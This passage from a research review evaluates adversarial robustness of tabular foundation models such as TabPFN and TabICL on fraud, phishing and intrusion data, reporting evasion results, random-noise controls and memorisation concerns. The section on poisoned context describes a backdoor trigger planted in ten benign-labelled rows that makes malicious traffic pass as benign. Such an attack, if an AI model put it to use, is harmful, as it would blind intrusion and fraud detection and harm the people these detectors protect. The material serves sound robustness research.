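| CTU | 198,128 | 756 | Too many columns | Fits |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | Too many columns | Too many columns |
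| CIC-IDS2017 | about 2.8 million | over 80 | Needs subsampling | Needs subsampling |

Subsampling is risky when the attacked class is rare. A random 10,000 rows of CTU would contain only about 70 botnet rows. Researchers can balance the classes instead, but then half of the context is botnet traffic. If the model treats that proportion as the real botnet rate, it will multiply the odds of "botnet" by about 140, so a flow with a true probability of 1% gets a score of about 59%. The model would then raise many false alarms. It would also look more robust, because an attacker would have to make botnet traffic much more like normal traffic to bring its score below 50%.

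A tabular foundation model can still predict poorly on a dataset that fits into its context. In the comparisons Prior Labs reports, carefully tuned conventional neural networks did best on large datasets, on data where the test rows come later than the training rows, and on data where the test rows come from a new group, such as another hospital. Fraud and intrusion data often have all three properties.

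### Separate threat models for the query and the context

Changing the query is an ordinary evasion attack, with a distance or a cost as its budget. An attacker can also change the context, which is a form of poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The natural budget is then the number of rows the attacker can insert or change, and the feasibility constraints have to cover labels as well as columns.

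To study context attacks realistically, researchers need to know who supplied each row and who labelled it. A fraudster may be able to make a series of payments that the bank records as legitimate, but probably can't change the label on someone else's payment. A table with only features and outcomes doesn't show who supplied or labelled each row.

### Evasion on three TabularBench datasets

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFNv2 and the first version of TabICL with a clean context and an attacker who can read all of it. The team, which overlaps with TabularBench's, used that benchmark's attacks and datasets, except CTU and malware, which exceeded the 500-column limit. They capped the context at 10,000 rows for the remaining datasets. They drew samples with ten random seeds, with and without balancing the classes, and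 kept the sample on which TabPFNv2 predicted best.

The table shows the percentage of the attacked class that each model classified correctly before and after CAA, TabularBench's standard attack.

| Model | Lending Club | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
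| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models. This is true compared with STG, but not in general. Under attack, both foundation models did better than four of the seven conventional models in the study on Lending Club and URL, and better than two on WiDS.

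The models also had very different amounts of data. The conventional ones, taken from TabularBench, had trained on the full training sets, while the foundation models had less than 1% of the Lending Club loans. When Djilani and colleagues raised the context from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, TabPFNv2's score under attack on Lending Club fell sharply, while TabICL's hardly changed. On URL, larger contexts seemed to help both models slightly. A researcher who subsampled Lending Club more heavily would therefore have judged TabPFNv2 to be more robust. These scores also may not hold for the million-row contexts that newer versions allow.

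The strength of the attack mattered just as much. On URL, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, which made it look like the most robust model. Adding the genetic search cut this to 20.2%. Both foundation models' scores on URL fell by more than half when that search ran for 200 generations instead of 50. The figures in the table come from 100 generations, so they probably overstate robustness.

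Keeping the context secret may offer some protection, depending on the dataset. On Lending Club, TabPFNv2's accuracy was 46.0% when the attacker built adversarial examples with a tenth of the context, and 9.2% when the attacker had all of it. On WiDS, the results were closer, at 36.9% and 30.8%. But the attacker could also build the examples on VIME, a conventional network. This reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy on Lending Club to 9.9%, about as low as with a direct attack, but hardly worked on URL, where accuracy was 90.0%.

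Djilani and colleagues also used the context for defence, replacing its rows with adversarially altered copies that kept their original labels. This raised TabPFNv2's score under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on Lending Club without reducing its score on unaltered loans. The defence needed a strong attack to generate the copies. When CAPGD generated them, TabPFNv2 caught 94.7% of phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, about the same as with no defence.

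### Two intrusion datasets and a random-noise control

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, from November 2026, compares TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. N-BaIoT contains traffic from household devices, some of them infected by botnets. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows, balanced between the classes, and 1,000 test rows. TabPFN-2.5 could have taken 50 times as many labelled rows, so its size limit did not require so few.

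The researchers cleaned the data more carefully than most. They removed duplicates, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any column that could separate the classes with at least 97% accuracy by itself. This second step removed seven columns from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT. All seven CIC-IDS2017 columns measured packet sizes, and four of them described the server's replies, as one would expect if the single web page used in the staged attacks made them identifiable. Every model still averaged above 99.5% accuracy on both datasets, perhaps because combinations of the remaining columns give the same information as the removed ones.

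For the evasion test, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each model, attacked the imitation with PGD and tried the altered rows on the original. They measured the budget ε in each column's standard deviations. They then repeated the test with random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each column. The useful figure is the attack's success rate minus the noise's.

| Model | Gap on CIC-IDS2017, in percentage points | Gap on N-BaIoT, in percentage points |
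|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, falling to 0.6 at 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, rising to 51.4 at 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 |

The TabICL results show why the random-noise control is useful. At the largest budget on CIC-IDS2017, the attack often fooled TabICL, but noise did almost as well. The attack's search for a direction therefore added little, and without the control the attack would have looked successful. TabICL is still vulnerable, and an attacker who can succeed with random changes has an easier job, but this setting can't show whether one attack is better than another.

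The noise may also have succeeded by producing impossible rows, since it changes every column independently and so breaks the arithmetic rules that relate columns to each other. The researchers didn't enforce these rules on the attack either, and they describe their results as showing weaknesses in the model rather than proving that real traffic could exploit those weaknesses.

The noise control is slightly weaker than "equal-sized" suggests. An attack can change every column by the full limit ε, while uniform noise changes a column by only ε/2 on average, and its typical L2 distance is about 58% of the maximum. Some of the gap between the attack and the noise could therefore come from larger changes rather than a better direction. Noise that moves every column by exactly ε, up or down at random, would be a stricter test.

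### Poisoned context on easy data

The same paper tests attacks on the context. In the strongest attack, the researchers set certain columns to a fixed extreme value, the "trigger", in ten of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows benign. They then added the trigger to malicious test rows. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of these test rows as benign and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign, with little loss of accuracy on normal traffic.

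The attack's success rate against XGBoost was zero in this test only because the researchers trained XGBoost on clean rows as a control. The result doesn't show that XGBoost resists poisoning, and earlier work they cite did plant such triggers in XGBoost's training data.

The researchers tested a subtler attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling as much as 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class hardly changed accuracy. The datasets may be the main reason, because if even the test rows nearest the other class are easy to classify, the attacker has little confusion to exploit. The researchers limit the finding to this selection method, and testing the method properly would require the harder datasets they call for.

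### Forty-nine small datasets

Biloš and colleagues used a much wider variety of datasets. They tested TabPFNv2 and XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, and compared TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and a third foundation model, Mitra, on 24 of them. They designed eight ways of disturbing the data, mostly to exploit how the models use context. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the eight on the 24 datasets.

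| Disturbance | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central context rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Reweight the main and minor patterns of variation | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |
| Add wrongly labelled rows at the centre of each class | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Testing on many datasets revealed differences that one or two could easily have hidden. The rank change badly hurt the other two models but had almost no effect on Mitra. The damage also varied so much between datasets that the 95% interval for TabPFNv2's 8.0-point drop runs from 2.4 to 15.1. Foundation models were not generally more fragile, since TabPFNv2 had a higher average accuracy than XGBoost under every disturbance on the full 49 datasets, though for ranks the difference was within the margin of error.

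The rank result needs some caution because XGBoost lost about nine points. Decision trees depend almost entirely on the order of values, so ranks should barely affect XGBoost if the context and query rows go through the same conversion. The conversion probably lost information or treated the two sets of rows differently, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with foundation models.

The study gave up realism for breadth. No dataset has more than 2,000 rows, four are artificial, and one of those has random labels that no model can predict. The 49 datasets include phishing and credit data, but the 24 used to compare the foundation models do not. Among those 24, the closest to an adversarial setting is a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. It also seems unlikely that anyone would replace all of a bank's values with ranks. The tests help diagnose how models work, but the performance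 drops don't measure what an attacker could achieve.

The datasets are also not all independent. Six contain different measurements of the same 2,000 handwritten digits, and two are copies of the same breast cancer data. Treating them as separate makes the average look more certain than it is.

### Whether the model has seen the data before

The evidence of overlap is strong for language models that read tables as text. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. It lists Adult and German Credit, both common in attack research, among the datasets at high risk. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that memorisation tests can miss overlap in smaller and open models, so a clean result is only weak evidence that there is no overlap.

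Measured overlap varies among models pretrained on collections of real tables. *FlexTab* (2026) reports exact copies of 8 of its 158 evaluation tables among about 300,000 pretraining tables, though an exact search can miss copies with renamed columns or missing rows. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) introduces a model trained on four million web tables and estimates that up to a third of its benchmark tables may have been in the training data. It reports no clear effect of this overlap on accuracy, and the model's lead over XGBoost was larger on tables confirmed to be absent from the training data.

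Overlap is much less of a concern for models that learn only from generated tables, including the TabPFNv2 and TabICL models that Djilani and colleagues attacked. *TabICLv2* (2026) also provides the code that generates its pretraining tables, so outsiders can check it. But real data can still influence these models. The final version of the first TabPFN was chosen by its results on real datasets, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant, Real-TabPFN, that continued training on real tables. Researchers therefore need to check the exact file they download, not just the model's name.

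None of these studies measured how overlap affects robustness, and it could plausibly make models look more or less robust. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test rows correctly, but ten of those only because it has memorised them. If its memory depends on exact values, any small change makes it misclassify those ten. Even if the other 80 withstand every attack, the attack success rate is 11% (10 of 90). It would be zero if the model had not memorised those ten rows, because it would have misclassified them before any attack. Overlap therefore makes the model look more fragile by attack success rate, but robust accuracy is 80% in both cases.

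If the model is instead unusually confident near memorised rows, as it may be with duplicates, the attack may also fail on the ten rows, which would raise robust accuracy to 90%. Random noise could help distinguish these cases, because it would change predictions that depend on exact values but not the confident ones.

A more reliable check is to repeat the attack on rows that the model can't have seen. Phishing addresses collected after September 2026, for example, can't have influenced the original release of TabPFN-3.5. Phishing changes over time and the newer data may be harder, so researchers would need to run the same test on a model trained from scratch to separate the effect of this change from that of overlap.
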